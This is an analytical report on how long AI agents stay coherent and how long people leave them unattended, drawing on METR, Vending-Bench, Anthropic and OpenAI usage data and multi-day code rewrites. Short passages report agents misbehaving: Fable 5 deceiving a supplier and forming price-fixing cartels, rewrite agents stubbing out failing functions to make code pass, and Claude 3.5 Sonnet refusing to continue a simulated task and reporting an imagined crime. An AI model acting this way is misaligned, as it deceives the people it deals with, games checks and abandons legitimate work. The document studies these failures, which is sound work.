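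Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes details of bottlenecks, the most direct evidence of how long research has to wait for compute. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

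The finding nevertheless surprised some well-informed people. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

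Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen's report for Epoch AI, also concludes from early evidence that it cannot. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore comes from people and agents working together, and a run like Fable 5's, which went on for days without anyone involved, is still a poor model of how a leading company does its most important research.

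## Tests of coherence over long continuous runs

A run can fail because the agent can't do one of the steps, or because it goes on so long that the agent loses track of what it is doing. METR's data cannot separate these causes, because tasks that take people longer are usually also harder. A few researchers have therefore built tests that keep every step easy and increase only the number of steps.

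A long chain of easy steps is more likely to fail than a short one even if the agent never deteriorates, as in the half-life model. An agent loses coherence when its later steps go wrong more often than its early ones because it has drifted from its goal or no longer has an accurate picture of the situation.

### What can go wrong as a run continues

A model's only record of a run is its context, the text that the scaffold gives it at each step. Each model has a maximum context length, and many start to use information less reliably long before they reach it. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold can drop the oldest text or use compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary. Both methods lose details. If the summary omits an instruction never to change a certain database, the agent will continue as if it had never received that instruction.

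The agent can also save notes in a memory file outside the context and read them later. A more drastic remedy is to restart with a new copy of the agent, whose context contains only the original instructions and perhaps some notes. This removes failed attempts from the context, but it doesn't correct errors in the notes or undo changes the agent has already made to files and accounts.

| Possible cause of failure | Example | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
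|---|---|---|---|
| Filled context | The agent overlooks a fact among thousands of lines of output | Compaction | The summary may omit the fact |
| Lossy summaries | A ban on changing a database disappears | A memory file with the exact wording | The agent may never read the file |
| The agent's own errors | The agent records a failed test as passed and builds on it | A fresh restart from checked notes | Someone has to find the error |
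| Loops | The agent keeps repeating a command that has no effect | A limit on repetition, or a restart | The new copy may enter the same loop |
| Shifting goals | The agent pursues a side problem and drops the main task | Repeating the original instructions | The agent may have misread them from the start |

### Simple additions over many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes the most controlled test, which reduces the work to addition and requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models were given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result.

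The five largest of the seven models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. The researchers also checked whether each addition was correct given the previous total, so that one wrong total did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the run went on.

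Either the growing context or the errors in it could explain the decline. To tell which, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate than on their first turn, an effect of context length, while very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfect. But the models, including the largest, made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

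Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to produce likely continuations of text, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the word list and all the earlier words were still in the context, whereas an agent several days into a project often can't work out its situation again from the beginning. Today's leading agents reason before they act, so they probably copy their own mistakes less than the models that failed this test, but they could still base later work on something false.

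Two remedies had mixed success. Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns helped it last much longer, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their totals at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but it also filled their contexts sooner and later made their accuracy collapse. The Qwen3 thinking models often failed at the checks, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

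Adding numbers is far simpler than an agent's usual work. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step of such a run was wrong.

### A simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested coherence on a task closer to a job, running a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from the price, the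 weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in three kinds of memory. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. The longest runs covered 222 simulated days. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, or 9 to 18 seconds per message, and used about 25 million tokens.

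Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, who worked on it for five hours. But the model's worst run ended with $476, and it sold nothing in at least one run.

The breakdowns usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email, although they sometimes came later that day. A person would have waited or looked again when the second agent reported that it had nothing to stock. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When it then discovered that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to continue.

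Other models reacted differently to similar problems. OpenAI's o3-mini typed out its intended actions instead of calling the tools for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, but recovered after noticing that the delivery email had arrived after it tried to restock.

Length alone does not explain these failures well. In a run of 1,076 messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already searching for emergency contacts by message 190. The agent made its original mistake early and had the rest of the run to make things worse.

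### Whether a full memory caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each of nine models stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input could not fully explain the breakdowns.

This correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory would fill on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. That higher figure doesn't show that full memories cause failure either, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will take more days both to fill its memory and to stop selling. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memories had filled. By then the scaffold was dropping old text, so forgetting could have contributed to the failures even though the input had stopped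 growing.

A better test had GPT-4o mini run the shop and changed only the size of its memory, to 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. The versions with more memory did worse. This suggests that the extra text distracted the model more than it helped, though the result is based on a few runs of one small, old model.

The notes made little difference. GPT-4o mini did not use its memory tools noticeably more when it had access to less of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never reread it, although writing it may have helped the model reason. Newer models may use notes better. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Anthropic, reports that a persistent memory improved Fable 5's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

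The daily fee may also have pushed the agents to keep working. When Backlund and Petersson removed it, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and appeared to get stuck in loops, skipping from one day to the next.

### What newer models do in the shop

The successor test lasts a simulated year and scores the agent by its bank balance at the end. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, reports that a typical run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, with the history trimmed at 69,000 tokens. In a May talk hosted by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Petersson put the length at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed.

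By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led an earlier leaderboard with $7,204.

The margins of error suggest that the leading models no longer collapse as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Astra's margin is $1,074, or 7% of its average. If one of its five runs had ended with nothing, the standard error would be at least 25% of the average, and the standard deviation would be larger. Opus 5's 19% margin also rules out such a run. But a shop that failed late in the year could still have a large balance, so these figures exclude only early or total collapses.

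Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. The gap does not necessarily mean that Astra lost coherence, because an agent can stay on task all year and still negotiate badly. Because a final balance is little help in explaining why a business did well, newer tests such as *AutoVend* (2026) examine separate parts of the operation and how performance changes over time.

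More thinking doesn't always help. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 states that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort rather than maximum effort.

The troubling behavior has also changed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The agent kept track of its goal and pursued profit persistently but dishonestly, which a supervisor who watches only for confusion would miss.

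### Shops and villages in the real world

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real customers in mid-2025. In Project Vend, described by IntuitionLabs, Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs had seven vending machines by that month. They had used six AI models, served more than 500 people and taken over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode with the founders, covers a store with a three-year lease and human staff, and a café in Sweden.

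These trials expose agents to problems that a simulation might omit, but they are weak evidence about what causes drift. The customers, software and model can all change during a trial, and nobody can rerun the same month with a shorter context. A shop may also be open for months while its agent makes only a few decisions a day.

The AI Village, run by AI Digest, gives agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and assigns them a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers nine months, 19 models and 16 goals that took 20 to 80 hours each. The agents initially worked two hours every weekday, and later four. At four hours a day, an 80-hour goal takes four weeks, but the agents are active for only about 12% of that time.

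Newer models still behaved strangely in the Village. When asked to empty an inbox, Gemini 3 Pro took a bad shortcut and archived every email at once. While playing chess, it seemed to believe, falsely, that a person was operating its computer and was slowing down for lack of coffee. It isn't obvious that either mistake required a long run.

### Whether longer work makes errors more random

A supervisor can prepare for a mistake that an agent makes every time, but not so easily for one that differs from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, investigated which kind becomes more common as models work for longer. They gave models the same question, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

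$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

On coding tasks, the score depends on which automatic tests an agent's program passes. Suppose the agent passes one test with probability $p$, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is then $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

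$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

Incoherence here measures how consistent an agent's failures are. It doesn't measure how often the agent fails or whether it gets confused during a run. An agent that passes the test 90% of the time is therefore more "incoherent" than one that passes it 10% of the time.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Since those questions also tend to be harder, Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly more random in attempts of above-median length than in shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

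Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM argued on LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), that the word "incoherence" was misleading, because a model with tiny errors, almost all of them random, would count as highly incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. RobertM also disputed the claims about larger models, for which the results were mixed, but accepted that the experiments could support a finding about task length.

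Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, one of the paper's senior authors, apologized for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it. Sohl-Dickstein still expects measured trends in types of error to predict the behavior of future systems better than thought experiments do. In the same discussion, one of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and said they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are related. That question is more important for long runs, because in the Vending-Bench breakdowns earlier errors led to later ones.

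The results also don't prove that length causes randomness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem justified than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than from deterioration in the models.

One of the study's experiments is also evidence against length as the cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model runs long without being told to, it may simply be struggling. However, small models trained to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure made more random errors with each step.

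Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number. An agent can rarely average its actions in the world, such as sending an email. Fable 5's price-fixing also shows that some misconduct recurs from run to run. Hägele and colleagues expected that badly chosen training goals could lead to such consistent failures.

### Steps, tokens and days

A "long run" can mean one with many steps, many tokens or many days on the clock, and the evidence for each is different.

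Some experiments have varied only the length of the context. GPT-4o mini did worse in the shop when it had more history. In the addition test, a longer error-free history hurt small models but hardly affected the largest. The error-free histories covered only 100 short turns, so this is weak evidence that large models would cope with contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The effect of the number of steps is harder to isolate, because more steps normally produce more text and more chances for error. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and divided them into more or fewer turns. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns, so the experiment showed no general rule. The clearest finding was that, at the same length, a history with more errors led to more new errors in models that didn't think first.

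None of these experiments varied clock time alone. Waiting has no obvious reason to harm an agent's performance by itself, because the model's weights don't change during a run and it computes nothing while waiting for a command to finish. But a password may expire or a colleague may edit a file in the meantime, and an agent that misjudges how much time has passed may not check. Researchers could test the effect of delays by giving an agent the same steps with and without long waits, and changing its surroundings during only some of the waits.

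Without such a test, a run that lasted for days is hard to interpret. Fable 5's 8.7-day research run involved about 3,000 calls to the model, only 50% more than the 2,000 messages in a Vending-Bench run of five to ten hours. An agent that takes 14 seconds per step and never waits would take about 18,000 steps in 72 hours, three times the number of messages in the longest typical Vending-Bench 2 runs. Someone planning to leave such an agent unsupervised for a weekend should therefore look for evidence from runs with a similar number of steps, however long those runs took.

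## Records of agents in use: how long they are left alone

In everyday use, people seldom leave agents alone for long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Three months earlier, that cutoff was under 25 minutes.

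The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the newcomers brought the figures down. It also suspects that people had gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

A later Anthropic study, covering about 400,000 sessions and 235,000 people up to April 2026, found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Heavy use is not evidence of long unattended runs, because someone can evidently spend half a working week with an agent in turns that mostly last less than a minute.

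A long turn isn't necessarily unattended either. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and approving one doesn't seem to end the turn, so a 45-minute turn could include dozens of approvals. The figures may also miss the longest runs, because they cover only interactive sessions. Many companies connect their own software to Anthropic's models through its API, where Anthropic sees individual actions but can't reliably link them into sessions. A customer's week-long agent run would appear in that data as thousands of separate actions.

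### Why long runs are rare

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts an extreme turn of 42 minutes with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable.

Converting between agent time and human time removes most of that contrast. At the speed ratios of 3 to 10 found for software tasks, an agent working without waits would need 30 to 100 minutes for a task that takes a human five hours. A 42-minute turn could contain between two and seven hours of human work, so the longest turns were about as long as the horizon would suggest. The median turn contains two to eight minutes of human work by the same conversion. Most users were giving the agent much smaller jobs than those it could complete half the time, which is sensible if they want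 a higher success rate.

Anthropic has better evidence for the overhang. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that habits and software were limiting their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Neither finding shows how much longer users could safely have left the agent alone.

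Users gradually let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking every action and start watching for problems, which still requires someone to be present.

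The agent itself often ends a turn early. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
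| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Requests for access or approval made up 23% of the agent's stops, and a faster model would not shorten the wait for an answer. The agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the tasks that could keep it running for a long time are also the most likely to be interrupted by questions.

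In the API data, however, people were less involved in complex work. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but an agent that takes thousands of actions in a run could still take several irreversible ones.

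These data end in early 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and other models with much longer horizons. More recent figures exist for a group of unusually heavy users.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its research staff use agents. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes success rates for tasks researchers gave agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

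The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Fortune (2026) mistook such estimates for running times when it covered OpenAI's earlier figures, and wrote of tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours". An agent working 3 to 10 times as fast as a person would finish such a task in 24 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes if it never had to wait.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI agent to classify each session's outcome and measured difficulty by the estimated human time. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and all of them had failed, a reported success rate of 46% would be 37% once they were counted.

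The September edition also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two editions' success rates can't be combined into one trend.

The rise from March to October also does not measure improvement in the agents alone. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, and success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. If a workload contained only these two types of task, and monitoring grew from a quarter to half of it, the average success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

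Total running time has grown quickly too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an October average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. That total could come from two agents working almost around the clock or from 300 runs of nine minutes each. More than two thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In OpenAI's September figures, such peaks included subagents, so some of these researchers may have been directing only one agent themselves.

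OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those few days are human task time. A task that takes a researcher three eight-hour days would take an agent 2.4 to 8 hours without waits, so the announcement doesn't imply that agents work unsupervised for days.

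### Naam's case against the horizon charts

Some observers see these figures as evidence that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's data and similar data from Google with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmark results into one score, which forecasters can convert into an estimated METR horizon.

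At 80% success, the predicted horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the one Naam derived for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one he derived for Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, whereas real work is messy. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

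The choice of 80% greatly affects both findings. The next table shows METR's curve fitted to OpenAI's two bands, treated as tasks of exactly three and six hours.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

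The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely grows. Neither trend is reliable, because this curve fits any two points perfectly and estimating the 80% horizons means extending it to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands.

Naam's largest ratios come from comparing the companies' results with a forecast of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. This is 177 times Google's horizon and 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured was 27 hours at 50% success. Assuming a slope of 0.6, the corresponding 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours, or 13 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. Much of Naam's criticism therefore applies to forecasts built on METR's data and not to the measurements.

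Naam's article lists three objections from critics, including that the index may not be the best basis for the comparison. A horizon grows exponentially as the index rises, so a small error in the score can become a large error in hours. The article's other comparison avoids this by using *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, and gives ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. Those ratios show that the scenario was too optimistic about practical work, but not whether METR's measurements are wrong.

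Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because, he writes, the company has not released any of comparable detail and quality. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported by The Rundown AI, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate doesn't give a success rate for tasks of a particular length, so it can't show whether Anthropic is far ahead. Even a large lead for Anthropic would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with predictions for its own models.

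The third objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A researcher may ask for an improvement that doesn't exist, or for a repair that requires access the agent lacks. If a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's October bands were impossible, the 50% horizon for the remaining tasks would be 4.4 hours instead of 2.4, and the 80% horizon would be 46 minutes instead of 17. If the same fraction were impossible at every task length, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80% of them, and an 80% horizon would mean very little. Comparing agents with people on the same tasks would show how much this matters, since people fail at some research tasks too.

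Another possible explanation is that the two sets of hours refer to people with different knowledge of the code. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to make the same changes. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its 2.4-hour horizon could equal 12 to 42 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes 27. This conversion is rough because the contractor comparison used only a few tasks, but it could account for the whole gap at 50% success. Errors in METR's human times matter less, since ErnestScribbler found that they would plausibly shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

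OpenAI's rule about interventions also lowers its figures. If a researcher steps in to save time, OpenAI doesn't count the task among those completed without intervention, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Nobody can step in during METR's tests.

In ordinary work, the time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. METR (2026) pointed out in January that when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with the models' success rate. The price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and METR's analyst did not know why there was no correlation.

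Whatever explains the gap, people who delegate ordinary work should expect results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's. An agent with a speed ratio of 10 spends 12 to 24 minutes on a task that takes a person two to four hours. At OpenAI's October success rate, more than half of those tasks would fail or need help, so an agent working through a series of them would need a person about every 22 to 44 minutes on average.

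### Projects that ran for days

A few teams have kept agents working on one project for a week or more. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports a similar translation of Prime Intellect's coding agent. The best-documented run of more than a day by a single main agent is still Fable 5's work on the NanoGPT training problem, which was an experiment rather than ordinary use.

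| | Bun | Prime Agent | NanoGPT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 11 days | Two weeks | 8.7 days |
| Agents | Up to about 64 at once | Over 2,000 in total | One main agent |
| Human involvement | One engineer, monitoring on most days | Staff set up the checks and helped set priorities | None during the run |
| How the result was checked | Existing tests, AI reviewers, later use | Comparison with the old version, AI reviewers, internal use | A fixed script and repeated training runs |

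Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the program's 1,448 files. About 50 automated workflows then translated the rest and repaired the result. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them.

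Sumner still had to intervene. About two minutes into the first full attempt, the agents began interfering with one another's files, and he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Changing the instructions stopped this within a few hours. Without supervision, the agents might have produced a great deal of this empty code.

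Sumner's hour-by-hour record shows that the agents also worked at night. Between midnight and 5:00 on 6 May, they saved 944 sets of changes. The longest gap in the record is about four hours, on the evening of 9 May. But the record doesn't show when Sumner was watching, so we know only that the longest unattended run was shorter than 11 days.

The testing was unusually strong. Bun already had a test suite that worked with either version of the program, and on one Linux system it made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a type of check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the release version silently skipped it.

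Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Sumner reported that Claude Code had used it since 17 June, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any public release.

Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours between them. The project took 11 days, or 264 hours, so it went about 23 times as fast as one engineer would have. If all 64 agents had worked the whole time, each would have been about a third as fast as an engineer.

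The token count suggests that much less was happening at any one time. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, an average of 726 per second. Seven agents writing continuously at 100 tokens per second could have produced nearly all of them, and each would then have been about three times as fast as an engineer. The project's overall speed is therefore very weak evidence of how fast one agent works.

It is also weak evidence of how long one agent can stay on track. Dividing Sumner's estimate by the number of files gives about four hours of human work per file, so much of the project resembled a queue of half-day jobs. The jobs depended on each other because the translated files had to work together, and combining the files revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. But the agents could list and divide up those errors too, and tests showed whether each repair had worked.

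Prime Intellect's rewrite went further in replacing human review with automatic checks. A lead agent divided up the work and wrote none of the product's code. Each part passed through a planner, a writer, a reviewer running on a different model, and a verifier that tested it on a fresh virtual machine. Parts that failed review or testing went back to the writer.

The main human task was to set up the checks. One test suite ran the old and new versions side by side with the same scripted inputs and compared their screen output, session records and requests to the model. Prime Intellect's staff found most of the remaining bugs by using the program. The company sells the virtual machines and model access that the agents used, so its account also serves as an advertisement.

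The project ran 2,000 agents in total over two weeks, on two machines that each supported a little over 100 at once. If about 200 had been active throughout, they would have run for an average of 30 hours. The true average was probably lower, because the machines are unlikely to have been full all the time. Most of the agents in this two-week project could therefore have run for less than a day.

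In both rewrites, the old program defined the correct result, so agents could compare their work with it at every stage and find errors before building on them. Most long projects lack such a standard. Someone who asks agents to design a new product or investigate an open question would have to judge much more of the work themselves.

Success stories also don't show how often agents succeed. Sumner did not expect the Bun rewrite to work when he started, and if he had given up after a week, he might never have written about it. Suppose agents complete only 12% of such projects, the chance METR's curve gave for a 72-hour run with no waits. If a hundred teams tried, twelve would still have a success to publish, and readers would probably hear little about the other 88.

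Prime Intellect's NanoGPT experiment is more informative in this respect, because the company reported 153 runs and said it continued only the most promising. OpenAI's task data also count failures, but the published bands stop at tasks that take a human eight hours, which an agent can finish in an afternoon. To estimate how often runs of several days succeed in ordinary use, companies would have to record every run from the start, including those that people abandoned, along with each human message.

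## Response times of people and institutions

Agents depend on people for answers, approvals and checks, and people can take hours to respond. If a manager is away for four hours, an agent with an urgent question may do nothing in that time. An agent that doesn't need a response, working at a speed ratio of 10, does 40 human hours of unchecked work in the same period. Doubling the speed ratio would double the unchecked work but would not bring the manager's answer any sooner.

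### Five questions

An example project contains 40 hours of human work and no waits for compute jobs. The agent stops five times, at equal intervals, to ask its manager a question, and each reply takes four working hours. The manager works from 9:00 to 17:00, so the answer to a question sent at 14:20 arrives at 10:20 the next morning. The agent starts at 9:00 on Monday and resumes as soon as each answer arrives, even in the evening.

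| Speed ratio | Agent's working time | Finish | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 hours | Thursday, 17:53 | 81 hours |
| 10 | 4 hours | Wednesday, 17:00 | 56 hours |
| 20 | 2 hours | Wednesday, 15:00 | 54 hours |
| Instant work | 0 | Wednesday, 13:00 | 52 hours |

Doubling the speed ratio from 10 to 20 would save two of the project's 56 hours, or less than 4%. Halving the reply time to two working hours would save almost 27 hours, because the project would then end on Tuesday afternoon. Starting on a Thursday would add a weekend and raise the total to 104 hours, although the agent would do the same work.

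The number of separate waits matters even more than their length. If the agent with a speed ratio of 10 sent all five questions together at 9:40 on Monday and received the answers four hours later, it would finish at 17:00 the same day. It can only do this if it knows its questions in advance, but in many projects the third question depends on what the agent did with the second answer.

An agent can also avoid waiting by guessing. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, all five guesses in a project will be right only about a third of the time. Guessing works best when the agent would otherwise stop to offer a choice of approaches, which was the most common reason Claude Code stopped in Anthropic's data. Guessing can't supply a missing password, and an agent that guesses it has permission removes the safeguard of having a person approve the action.

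### When submissions outpace reviewers

Code review provides unusually detailed records of human delay because the software that stores the code also logs the time of each step. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

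The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI use, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. Because more people were also submitting code, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

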